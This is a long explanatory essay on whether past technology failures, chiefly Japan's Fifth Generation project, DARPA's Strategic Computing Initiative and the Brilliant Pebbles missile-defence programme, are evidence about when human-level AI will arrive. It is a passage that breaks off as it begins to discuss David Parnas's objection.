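# Past technology failures as evidence about near-term artificial intelligence

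## What is the argument from past failures, and who makes it?

In the argument from past failures, people cite ambitious technical projects that failed as evidence that artificial intelligence (AI) on a par with human intelligence is very hard to build, far off or impossible. They usually present a set of these projects, or failure list. A common example is Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year state programme of the 1980s to build intelligent computers. Some lists include projects outside AI, such as Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan to put thousands of small missile interceptors into orbit. Opponents respond with persistence cases, which are successes that came after many failures, most often Edison's electric lamp and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. This exchange recurs in the dispute with different examples on each side, and is more a pattern than any one author's thesis.

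Human-level AI is a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Near-term AI is human-level AI that arrives within about ten years of the date of the claim, so people could make near-term forecasts in 1960 as well as in 2025. Many writers prefer the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and disagree about what would count. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, require a machine that matches or exceeds people at any cognitive task, and note that academics have no agreed test for AGI. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the machine must learn from as few examples as a person needs. A system that did most office work but needed a million examples where a person needs one might count as human-level AI under the looser definition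 but as another failure under Bouchard's.

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name and outlined a summer's work on machines that could use language and reason. For decades afterwards, most researchers wrote the rules of reasoning by hand. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge in a few hundred or a few thousand such rules. When that market collapsed at the end of the decade, much of the funding disappeared too, a slump known as an AI winter. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, became popular again in the 2010s. Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT in 2022, are large neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. In *Artificial Intelligence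 Then and Now* (2025), a column for Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh writes that AI began to exceed expectations after a long history of disappointment.

Many accounts add an earlier winter, from 1974 to 1980. Haigh disputes it in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), another column in the series. The main American interest group for AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. A few elite laboratories may have lost funding in those years, but the field as a whole was growing. Failure lists rely on a story of repeated boom and bust, and one of the two busts looks doubtful.

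### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Capable, well-funded people tried to build human-level AI, or something they took to be a large step towards it, and many of them said when they would succeed.
2. The dates passed and they had not succeeded.
3. A run of failures like this is more likely if the goal is very hard than if it is within reach.
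4. Today's attempt resembles the earlier ones in the respects that made them fail.
5. So today's attempt will probably fail too, or will take far longer than its promoters say.

Most of the dispute is about premise 4, which sceptics often leave unstated. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. In his 2018 essay *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, he wrote that thousands of researchers had been working on the problem for 62 years and that the field was at no sudden inflection point. When a reader objected that the tools really were better this time, Brooks answered that newcomers had been arguing that for more than sixty years. His observation about newcomers is fair, but it can't settle whether the tools are better now, because people would keep making that claim whether or not it had become true.

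*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) recounts a version of the argument from 1983. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck had published a book warning Americans that the Fifth Generation project would give Japan control of the computer industry. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, pointed out in a review that two founders of AI, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had made nearly identical claims for their own machines in 1958. The argument was therefore used against the Fifth Generation project before people began citing the project as a past failure. In 1984, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the Yale professor Drew McDermott warned a conference of AI researchers that the project might go nowhere and that a general loss of funding might follow.

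### Three conclusions of different strength

Authors who accept something like these premises draw quite different conclusions from them. The strongest is that human-level AI is impossible. Peter Kassan came close to this conclusion in "A.I. Gone Awry: The Futile Quest for Artificial Intelligence", a 2006 article in the magazine *Skeptic*. He wrote that fifty years of pursuit had yielded "nothing but promises and failures", and he compared the goal to a mirage. He also called AI a degenerating research programme, a term from the philosophy of science for a line of work that keeps patching its theories after each failure and predicts nothing new.

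A record of failure can't support a conclusion that strong. Every technology that works today went through a period when nobody had made it work, and its record then looked the same as an impossible technology's would have. Kassan bases most of his case on other grounds, such as how little anyone knew about modelling a synapse and how large a program would be needed to simulate a brain. Whether or not these claims are right, they don't depend on past failures to build AI.

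Brooks drew a more moderate conclusion, that the goal is harder than its promoters think. He attributed the lack of success to "a very hard goal" rather than to lazy or dull researchers. As support, he cited the British mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that sixty programmers could do the job in fifty years, or 3,000 programmer-years. Brooks estimated that researchers had spent at least a million person-years on AI since 1956. Replying to comments under the essay, he agreed that the field would get there eventually, unless people turned out not to be clever enough, and said only that it was a long way off.

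The count shows that Turing underestimated the work by a factor of more than three hundred, but it is less informative about how much work remains. We would see a million person-years without success whether the job takes 1.1 million or a hundred million.

The most modest conclusion from past failures is that current promises about AI should be discounted. If forecasters in a field have usually been too optimistic, it makes sense to adjust their successors' forecasts downward, though this doesn't directly show how hard AI is. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tested this view by reading histories of the field and tracing famous predictions back to their sources. He found real over-optimism, which peaked between 1956 and 1973. But he judged that the second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercially useful expert systems, and that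 few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect at all. If he is right, the over-optimism about human-level AI came from one generation of researchers, whose students grew cautious. Current promises should still be discounted, but the evidence for doing so is thinner than the phrase "repeated hype" suggests.

Authors easily move from discounting forecasts about AI to claiming that human-level AI is very unlikely soon. Bouchard's post lists recent forecasts about coding, radiology and self-driving cars that did not come true on time, and infers from them that people should be sceptical of talk of much greater abilities soon. That scepticism comes nowhere near justifying the post's headline claim that the probability of human-level AI by 2032 is well under 0.1 percent. The claim also depends on Bouchard's separate arguments about the limits of language models,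 so the missed forecasts don't justify it for a reader who rejects those arguments.

### What a failure is evidence about

A project can fail because the problem is hard, because its approach was wrong or came too early, or because the people who forecast success had no good grounds for doing so. Lists of past failures seldom separate these explanations, which have very different consequences for a new attempt.

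Some evidence bears on the problem itself. According to Haigh, AI researchers in the 1970s applied the new mathematics of computational complexity to their favourite tasks, such as planning and game playing. They repeatedly found that the tasks were NP-complete or worse, which means roughly that no known method solves every case without the running time exploding as the case grows. Faster computers do not change such a result. It still leaves room for methods that handle most cases well enough, and people plan and play games without solving every case.

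The failure of expert systems is better evidence about one approach to AI. The systems worked at first. The computer maker DEC said its systems for configuring orders saved more than $40 million a year. But people had to keep the rules up to date, and Haigh reports that DEC had 59 technical staff doing so by 1989. Few companies could afford that. The collapse that followed gives good reason to doubt that hand-written rules will scale, but little reason to doubt systems that learn from data, since these don't need staff to maintain rules by hand.

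An approach that fails may only have been tried too early. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, as Haigh notes, dismissed programs that learn by starting from a random network in two sentences, on the ground that none had met with any success. This was an argument from past failures against the ancestor of the technique behind today's language models. Brooks told a reader that the field had also written off backpropagation, the procedure by which a neural network corrects its connections after an error, as a dead end, and conceded, "We were wrong." By his account, the deep networks of the 2010s had the same structure as those of the 1980s, with more layers, some improvements in technique and thirty years' growth in computing power. The Dartmouth proposal, written by McCarthy and colleagues in 1955, had also misjudged the importance of computing power, stating that the main obstacle was people's inability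 to write the programs rather than machine capacity.

Other failures mostly discredit the forecasters. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, recalled that colleagues had promised the Pentagon's research agency too much and delivered less. They felt that they could not promise less in the next proposal than in the last, so they promised more. People under that pressure would overpromise whether the goal was easy or hard.

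Some of the most quoted forecasts are also weaker evidence than they look. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* (2021) reports that Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith called a computer that surpasses the human brain "the moonshot of all moonshots" in their 2021 Slate essay, "Why A.I. Moonshots Miss". A version of the essay in The Wire Science cites Simon's claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. It also cites a 1970 magazine quotation in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicts that machines will reach average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser checked both. Minsky denied saying it, and the article that quoted him is full of errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did write his sentence, but on the same page he expected people to keep an economic advantage in several kinds of work,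 including some kinds of problem solving.

Some of the failed predictions cited in the argument still stand as examples. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, and American Heritage magazine (2001) opened its own version of the argument with that line. Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the champion in 1997, about thirty years late, so their forecast is an example of a missed date but doesn't show that the goal was out of reach.

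### The persistence reply and the symmetry problem

The usual answer to a list of failed technologies is to compare the sceptic to someone in 1890 who declared that powered flight would never come. Flight succeeded after many failures, so the comparison refutes the claim that past failures make success impossible. It does not refute the claim that AI is harder than its promoters think. There is also still reason to discount forecasts, because many people who predicted flight before the Wrights were wrong about the date.

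Kassan anticipated the comparison with aviation and tried to use it to support his own argument. Within fifty years of the Wrights' first flight in 1903, he wrote, there were airlines, helicopters, jets and supersonic aircraft, whereas fifty years of AI had produced nothing comparable. But he counts aviation's fifty years from its first success and AI's from its first organised attempt. The proper comparison for AI's first fifty years is the decades of failed flying machines before 1903, and next to those, AI's record as of 2006 does not look unusual.

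Sceptics have their own examples of persistence. Brooks brought up alchemy, in which people tried for thousands of years to turn lead into gold without success. A year before ChatGPT, the columnist Bennett (2021), in *The AGI hype train is running out of steam*, grouped AGI with nuclear fusion and the true driverless car as things that would not happen soon. Both sides can keep citing historical examples, with alchemy and fusion on one side and lamps and aeroplanes on the other.

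Sceptics and enthusiasts both choose their historical cases after learning how they turned out. This produces selection bias, the distortion that arises when the outcome of a case determines whether it is included. The history of technology is long enough that anyone who looks can find five grand failures, whether human-level AI is ten years away or two hundred. A sceptic's list of five failures is therefore almost no evidence about which is true. The same goes for an enthusiast's list of five inventors who refused to give up.

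Lists of past failures are selective about forecasts as well as projects. They quote optimists such as Simon and Minsky, but many computer scientists at the time expected slower progress. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. About 27 percent expected human-level machines within twenty years, 32 percent expected them in twenty to fifty years, and 42 percent expected them to take more than fifty years, which meant after 2022.

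Even a comparison from within computing depends on who chooses it. Haigh observes that over-optimistic predictions from the same era about computer graphics and databases were eventually met and exceeded. His account of the 1980s compares expert systems with relational databases, the software that stores most corporate records in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, won their inventors the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and reached the market through start-ups with university ties. Expert systems collapsed as an industry, while relational databases produced Oracle, one of the most successful companies in the world. An author can pick whichever example suits the argument, but neither choice helps to decide which of the two today's language models resemble.

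## What did Japan's Fifth Generation project attempt, and what did its failure show?

Many lists of technology failures include Japan's Fifth Generation project. The institute that ran it built roughly the machine it had promised, and the machine ran at roughly the promised speed. But the project never produced computers that could translate, take dictation and reason, the goals that had made it famous.

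### The plan and the money

In the 1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked a computing association, the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), to study what should come after existing computers. Researchers from universities, government laboratories and industry formed a committee in 1979 and met well over a hundred times. This account comes from a history by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, which David Kahaner relayed to American readers in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993).

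The committee published its ideas in JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). It wanted computers that would raise productivity in offices, farming and fishing and help the country cope with an ageing population. It also wanted Japan to stop following other countries' designs. Some of its targets were very specific:

- **Translation:** a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy, with human translators doing the rest, at no more than 30 percent of the cost of human translation.
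- **Speech:** a "phonetic typewriter" that takes dictation with about 10,000 words and corrects its errors by analysing meaning.
- **Question answering:** systems for specialised fields, with at least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules of inference.
- **Go:** play at about amateur grade 1, the level of a good club player.

The committee also described an ideal in which a person would say in ordinary language what a program should do, and the computer would write the program. The committee scheduled prototypes for 1990.

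According to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, MITI announced the project at a conference in October 1981, alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened the following April under Kazuhiro Fuchi, with about 40 researchers on loan from Japanese companies. In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984), Brian Gaines recalled that the project shocked the West, where AI did not yet have that kind of official standing. He also complained that much of the press had confused it with MITI's separate programme for fast numerical supercomputers.

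John McCarthy, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, visited ICOT and made a forecast that looks accurate in hindsight. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he wrote that building the parallel machines was a straightforward engineering task that would almost certainly succeed. He doubted that the project could make computers intelligent in ten years, because common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. He asked who at ICOT was working on common sense and was told that no one was.

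*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the best figure for the budget, 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million. Furukawa's breakdown adds up to about the same total, with about 8 billion yen for the first three years, 22 billion for the next four, 21 billion for 1989 to 1991 and 3.6 billion for an eleventh year that MITI added. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) lists another 1.3 billion for each of two follow-on years, which probably explains why some accounts give a total of 57 billion. Dollar totals vary more because Ishikawa's conversion assumes 130 yen to the dollar, while the dollar was worth well over 200 yen in the project's early years.

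The project's budget was modest for its aims. In 1991, the last full year of the original plan, MITI spent 7.2 billion yen, and the project employed 90 people at ICOT and about 500 at companies. Japan's electronics and communications equipment industry spent about 2,150 billion yen on research in 1990.

### The bet on logic programming

In most programming languages a programmer writes a sequence of steps. In logic programming the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer finds the steps by searching for a proof. ICOT began with Prolog, a logic programming language that grew out of work in Marseille and Edinburgh. A complete Prolog program can be three lines long:

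```
parent(hanako, kenji).
parent(kenji, yuki).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts: Hanako is a parent of Kenji, and Kenji is a parent of Yuki. The third is a rule, in which capital letters stand for unknowns. X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z.

Suppose a user asks for Hanako's grandchildren. The computer matches the question to the rule, which sets X to Hanako. It then looks for a child of Hanako and finds Kenji in the first fact, then looks for a child of Kenji and finds Yuki in the second. The programmer never wrote a procedure for finding grandchildren, and the same three lines will also find Yuki's grandparents.

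Each of those matches is one logical inference, so the answer took three. JIPDEC's committee measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS) and estimated that an ordinary computer needed between 100 and 1,000 machine instructions for each inference. It estimated that the computers of 1981 ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. It wanted machines that ran at 100 million to a billion, which is at least a thousand times faster.

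No single processor of the period could come close to that, so the plan called for about a thousand working together. Ordinary programs are hard to divide among processors because each step may depend on the one before. Logic programs looked easier to divide. To find the grandchildren of Hanako, who has four children, four processors could each search for the children of one of them. Different processors could also work on different conditions of a rule. And because the programmer states what is true rather than the order of steps, the machine could in principle divide the work itself.

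Logic therefore seemed to let researchers both write down the knowledge a translation program needed and run that program on a thousand processors. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992), David Warren credited this idea to Fuchi and called it clear and far-sighted, though he thought outsiders took some time to understand it.

Prolog turned out to be a poor fit for the parallel half of the plan. It tries alternatives one after another and has no way to describe many processes that run at once and communicate. Furukawa called this lack of concurrency a serious problem. Kazunori Ueda designed a new language called GHC, and ICOT made it the core of KL1, the language its researchers used for nearly everything they wrote afterwards.

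KL1 uses committed choice, which *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) identifies as the point where the project left Prolog behind. Each rule starts with a test, called a guard, and the computer runs only the first rule whose guard succeeds. Suppose Hanako has a second child, Mari, and Kenji has no children. Prolog tries Kenji, finds nothing, then goes back and tries Mari, whereas a committed-choice program that has settled on Kenji does not go back.

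This made it much easier to run many processes at once, since the machine no longer had to keep track of alternatives it might return to. But programmers lost the automatic search that had made logic attractive for AI, and had to write it themselves. They also had to specify how to divide the work among processors. Warren doubted that the result was still logic programming in the original sense.

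### What ICOT built

ICOT first built workstations for Prolog, then a series of parallel inference machines for KL1. Progress looked slow in October 1989, when the Los Angeles Times reported on a machine with 64 processors and quoted a critic who remembered the promise of 1,000. According to Uchida, ICOT had machines with about 1,000 processors by the end of the project. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) gave the measured speed as 150 million LIPS, which was within the planned range.

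Warren thought people underestimated this result. When MITI announced the project, the best Prolog systems ran at 40,000 LIPS and large parallel computers hardly existed. He calculated that speed had improved more than a thousandfold, even though an inference in KL1 does slightly less than one in Prolog. He also admired PIMOS, a complete operating system that ICOT had written in KL1. He compared the feat to climbing Everest and said it might bring no immediate economic benefit.

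ICOT's best application was probably MGTP, a program that proves mathematical theorems. Its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, which is hard to achieve when nobody can predict where a search will branch, and a later version settled some open problems in algebra. Another program, Helic-II, predicted possible judgments in criminal cases from the penal code and past decisions, but Uchida admitted that the ultimate goal of the legal work was "still very far away". Researchers also built a system for understanding natural language and programs for comparing protein sequences. According to Feigenbaum and Shrobe, all the applications remained demonstrations.

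In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The New York Times story, reproduced in Thayer Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals and produced little that Japan's computer makers wanted. Fuchi said that critics had once called the project reckless and now blamed it for falling short of such grand goals. A MITI-appointed committee rated the work highly as research but judged that companies would not be able to sell it within a few years. Carl Hewitt, a long-standing critic of logic programming, writes in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that the companies refused to make products from ICOT's hardware.

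### Why the companies did not want it

The usual explanation for the project's failure is that ordinary processors overtook its specialised ones. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Wolfgang Bibel, 1992) described how a specialised machine takes years to design, and by the time it is ready, general-purpose machines have improved enough to cancel its advantage. Bibel still believed that special hardware could in principle help a logical language.

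During the follow-on project, ICOT wrote software that translated KL1 into C, a standard programming language, so that KL1 programs could run on ordinary workstations. Uchida reports that a DEC workstation reached 3.7 million LIPS, while Furukawa's figures imply about 200,000 for one processor in a parallel inference machine. So within about two years of the machines' completion, a commercially available processor was running ICOT's language about eighteen times as fast as the processor ICOT had designed for it. About forty DEC workstations would have matched the whole machine's 150 million LIPS if passing messages between them had taken no time.

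This explains why nobody bought the hardware, but it can't fully explain the project's failure. If slow hardware had been the main problem, moving the software to faster machines should have fixed it. By late 1994 more than 2,100 people had downloaded files from ICOT's free software collection, and dozens of universities were teaching with the new version of KL1, but industry had not taken up the software.

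It was also hard to persuade people to use the software. Ehud Shapiro (1992), whose work on concurrent logic languages had influenced ICOT, said that he and others had expected the project to prove beyond doubt that logic programming was superior, but that it had shown only that the approach was practical. He blamed this partly on the short time left for applications, and more on researchers developing them in an artificial setting rather than for people who needed them. Warren found KL1 too low-level for most users and too high-level to be an efficient base for other languages. He favoured a language that kept Prolog's search and added KL1's features, but he was not a neutral judge, because he had built one.

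A better language might have won more users, but it would not have produced a good translator, because somebody has to supply the facts and rules in any logic language. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel illustrated how many facts that could take with the sentence "The box was in the pen." To translate it, a person or program must know that a box fits in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen. People know an enormous number of such things and have never written most of them down. JIPDEC's committee planned a knowledge base of 20,000 rules. Even DEC's rules for configuring computer orders had needed a large staff to maintain them.

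Some of the project's supporters blamed its planning. Warren thought ten years of basic research should not have followed fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliverables, and he noted that most researchers returned to their companies after three years. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, argued that the managers should have set each stage's goals in light of the previous stage. They wrote that with a fixed deadline and concrete targets, much of the last stage is inevitably spent on development instead of research.

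They have a point about the hardware, which ICOT kept building long after the trend in ordinary processors was visible. But ICOT could change its mind about something fundamental, as it did when it abandoned Prolog because the language did not suit its purpose. A looser plan might have saved several billion yen, but it is much harder to see how it would have supplied the missing common sense.

### The case for calling it a success

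Several participants and historians deny that the project failed. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that the government meant to fund basic research that would benefit the whole world, and that commercial competitiveness was never the goal. In *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, Ueda (2018) describes the technical goal as parallel inference technology for processing knowledge. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* (1992) describes a similar goal and doesn't mention translation or speech.

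The project met its narrow technical goal. Furukawa reported that the formal target was a prototype with a thousand processors and a speed of 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), and ICOT delivered one near the bottom of that range. The project also trained people, which Evan Tick, who had worked there, considered its most neglected success. In *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), he described engineers from rival companies working together, using electronic mail and earning doctorates in unusual numbers. Uchida counted about 30 researchers from the project who moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993.

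Competitiveness was one of the project's goals, despite the claim that it never was. JIPDEC's committee wrote in 1981 that the project would help Japan meet international competition, strengthen its computer industry and give it bargaining power. The committee also hoped for international cooperation, and Nakamura and Shibuya emphasize only that part of its aims. The committee published the numerical targets for speech and translation, so foreign journalists did not invent them.

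The favourable reviews should also be discounted somewhat. Warren, Shapiro and Tick wrote for an evaluation workshop in 1992, while MITI was deciding what to do with ICOT. Shapiro joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had waged psychological warfare on two MITI officials at the workshop, standing up one after another to praise the project and ask for its extension. These people knew the work well, but several depended on the survival of the field. They had little reason to exaggerate their technical criticisms, so those criticisms are better evidence than their overall verdicts.

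### The American programme

The United States ran a similar program at the same time. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to Japan, and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. DARPA aimed to build a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. All three were meant to use the same advances in chips, parallel computers and AI software.

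While MITI relied on a central institute and a single programming language, DARPA gave contracts to many companies and universities and supported several designs of parallel computer. Its managers could also drop a project that disappointed them. In the late 1980s they dropped the self-driving vehicle, which could follow roads slowly but had trouble with ordinary things such as shadows. The programme advanced parallel computing, and DARPA's planning research led to software that helped the army schedule transport in the 1991 Gulf War, but the programme did not produce the general machine intelligence that its planners had described to Congress.

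MITI concentrated its money and followed a schedule, while DARPA spread its money and changed its plans. Neither programme produced machines that could reliably understand speech or a landscape. This makes bad management a less likely explanation for the failures, which probably had a cause common to both programmes.

However, the Japanese and DARPA projects both relied heavily on hand-written rules and knowledge, both used 1980s computers, and DARPA's planners had been watching Japan. Their failures are therefore closer to one test of one family of methods in one decade than to two separate tests. We would expect both projects to fail if machine intelligence were centuries away, but also if hand-written knowledge were the wrong method, or if the right method needed far more computing power than anyone had.

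### What became of the goals

Forty-five years after JIPDEC's committee published its targets, machines meet most of them. Go programs first reached strong amateur grades around 2010, with a method that nobody at ICOT had been using. They played out thousands of partly random games from a position and favoured the moves that won most often. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals.

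Dictation software with a vocabulary of more than 10,000 words reached home computers in 1997, only a few years after ICOT's final demonstrations. It used statistical models fitted to recordings of people talking. Neural networks have since replaced those models and handle accents and noise far better.

Translation took longer, and the target is hard to check because the committee never defined 90 percent accuracy. But machines now routinely produce a draft that a professional corrects, as the committee imagined. The draft costs far less than 30 percent of the price of a human translation, though the saving shrinks if someone checks every sentence. In 2025 Apple and Google both released live translation of spoken conversation for consumer phones or earphones. Machine translation now uses neural networks trained on huge collections of text and speech, which can handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's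 without hand-written rules about playpens.

Language models also answer questions in specialised fields, and by 2025 programmers were routinely using them to turn plain-language descriptions into working programs. They still give confident wrong answers, so by a strict standard they may fall short of the reliable consultant the committee had in mind. They also miss the target of 10,000 inference rules, because they have no such list of rules. The committee had mistaken its method for part of the goal when it set that target.

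Logic programming remained in use after the project. IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used Prolog to analyse the grammar of the clues, but Prolog was one component in a largely statistical system. None of the successes above depends on logic programming. The failure of the Fifth Generation project was good evidence against its approach, and later events have strengthened it.

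The project correctly expected AI to need parallel machines, but it designed them for the wrong kind of computation. Modern AI runs on thousands of processors at once, but they mostly do regular arithmetic on large tables of numbers, not the irregular symbolic searches for which ICOT designed its hardware. MITI's other project, the numerical supercomputer, was closer to what AI turned out to need. Its target, according to Gaines, was 10 billion arithmetic operations a second. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken that supercomputer about a million years. ICOT could not have built a modern language model even if it had chosen neural networks in 1982.

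The project revealed much less about how difficult its goals were. Warren thought ICOT had spent too much of its effort on hardware and operating systems and too little on the knowledge-processing software at the centre of the original idea, and McCarthy had found nobody working on common sense. Because ICOT barely attempted these parts, its failure gives little evidence of how hard they were. Nobody in 1992 could have used its results to tell whether good machine translation and general question answering were more than ten years away, as turned out to be the case, or would never come.

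## What was Brilliant Pebbles, and what did its cancellation show?

The Fifth Generation project ran to its planned end, and ICOT could measure the machine it had built. The Pentagon ended Brilliant Pebbles at a much earlier stage, in December 1993, before anyone had put one of its interceptors into orbit or hit a missile with one.

Brilliant Pebbles was a weapons programme, not an attempt at AI. It comes up in arguments about computing because it depended on a bold forecast that a chip small enough to fit in a missile's nose would soon do the work of a supercomputer. Computing did improve that much, and the programme's main difficulties had other causes, so its cancellation is not a fair warning about other plans that rely on fast chips.

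### From Smart Rocks to Brilliant Pebbles

An intercontinental missile is easiest to destroy in its first few minutes, while its engines burn. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), written by advisers to the American missile-defence programme, explained that the missile is bright, large and fragile during this boost phase. Once the engines stop, it releases about ten warheads, and perhaps many decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. An interceptor that hits the missile during the boost phase destroys everything on board.

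A 2026 talk to the American Physical Society, *The "Golden Dome"*, pointed out that interceptors on land, at sea or in aircraft can't reach the missile in time from a safe base. The interceptors would therefore have to be in orbit. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004) traces this idea to a 1960 Pentagon study. The study's researchers already saw the main drawback, which was that they would need many thousands of interceptors in space, with only a small fraction in position to attack at any moment. Baucom was the missile-defence agency's historian and plainly admired the programme, but he documents its troubles in detail.

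In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for defences that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the research, and critics nicknamed the program Star Wars. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had advised Reagan's campaign, promoted a design called Smart Rocks, in which at least 423 large battle stations would each carry dozens of small missiles. The Air Force said it had no technical merit. But by 1987 the rival laser weapons were still far from ready, and the Pentagon approved a similar plan with several hundred "garage" satellites, each holding about ten interceptors. A single Soviet anti-satellite weapon could destroy a garage and all its interceptors.

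Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed getting rid of the garages. Each interceptor, or pebble, would orbit alone with its own sensors and computer, so an attacker would have to find and destroy thousands of them separately. Wood thought manufacturers could build pebbles from parts only slightly more advanced than those in video cameras and scientific workstations, and that an effective pebble could weigh as little as 1.5 to 2.5 kilograms.

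A pebble would wait in a protective shell, called a life jacket, that supplied power and communications. After a human commander gave permission to fire, it would drop the shell, pick out a missile whose engine was still burning and steer into its path. It needed no explosive, because the collision would release about six times as much energy as the pebble's weight in TNT. Wood said that a pebble would see and compute well enough, and carry enough knowledge of tactics, to do this without supervision. But people would work out the tactics beforehand, and a pebble was expected only to intercept missiles.

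### The absentee ratio

A pebble orbiting at 400 kilometres travels at about 8 kilometres a second and circles the Earth in roughly an hour and a half, so it can't stay over a missile field. Most pebbles would have been over oceans or other countries when an attack began. Wood's preferred fleet of 7,000 would have kept about 700 over the Soviet Union. The absentee ratio is the number in orbit divided by the number in place, here 7,000 / 700 = 10. The United States would have had to buy and launch ten more interceptors to have one more over the Soviet Union.

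Wood expected mass production to bring the price of a pebble down to $100,000. At that price, 7,000 pebbles would cost $700 million, or $1 million for each one in place. By the end of 1988, estimates had risen to between $500,000 and $1.5 million per pebble. At the top of that range, the fleet would cost $10.5 billion, or $15 million for each pebble in place. These figures exclude launch costs.

A ratio of ten also assumes that the missiles are scattered across a huge country. If an enemy launches them all from one area, only the pebbles near that area can help. Suppose a pebble can travel 1,000 kilometres before the missile's engines stop. It can then reach any missile within a circle of about 3.1 million square kilometres, and the Earth's surface is about 510 million. If the pebbles are spread evenly, only one in about 160 is close enough. More generally,

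absentee ratio ≈ 4R² / r²

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and r is the distance that a pebble can travel in time. Because r is squared, a missile whose engines burn for half as long roughly quadruples the ratio.

Planners can improve on an even spread by choosing orbits to suit a particular enemy. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, noted in *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) that orbits near the equator worked better against launches from the Middle East and polar orbits against launches from Russia. A fleet arranged for one enemy is therefore less useful against another.

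Wood knew that grouping the launchers would make defence harder. In his worst case, the Soviet Union would have grouped its mobile launchers tightly and fired everything at once, and the defence would have needed 100,000 pebbles. At $100,000 each, they would have cost $10 billion, which he still considered affordable.

### The cost-exchange test

An enemy can respond to a missile defence by building more missiles. In 1985 Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, said that the United States should deploy a missile defence only if the defence itself could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than adding to the offence. The second condition is called the cost-exchange test. If a defence fails this test, the enemy can add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them.

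Suppose, purely for illustration, that the Soviet Union could add a missile for $20 million. The table shows what the United States would have to spend on pebbles in response, assuming that one pebble is enough to destroy a missile and that launch is free.

| Price of a pebble | Launchers scattered (ratio of 10) | Launchers in one area (ratio of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1 million | $16 million |
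| $1.5 million | $15 million | $240 million |

At Wood's price, the defence passes whether or not the enemy keeps its launchers scattered. At the later price, it passes only if the enemy chooses to keep them scattered.

Launch and upkeep make the result worse. Baucom quotes Henry Cooper, a strong supporter of the programme who became director of SDIO in 1990, as writing that 1,000 pebbles would have cost $11 billion, including construction, launch, 20 years of operation and one replacement for each pebble. That is $11 million per pebble, or $110 million for each one in place if ten are needed to keep one there. This average overstates the cost of adding one more pebble, because some expenses are fixed, but it is still far above $1 million.

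### Parnas's objection

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, resigned from an SDIO advisory panel in June 1985, before Wood had proposed his pebbles. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that nobody could write trustworthy software to run a defence of the kind Reagan wanted. A failure list would have been easy to compile, since large software projects often went wrong. Parnas instead began with what this particular software would have to do:

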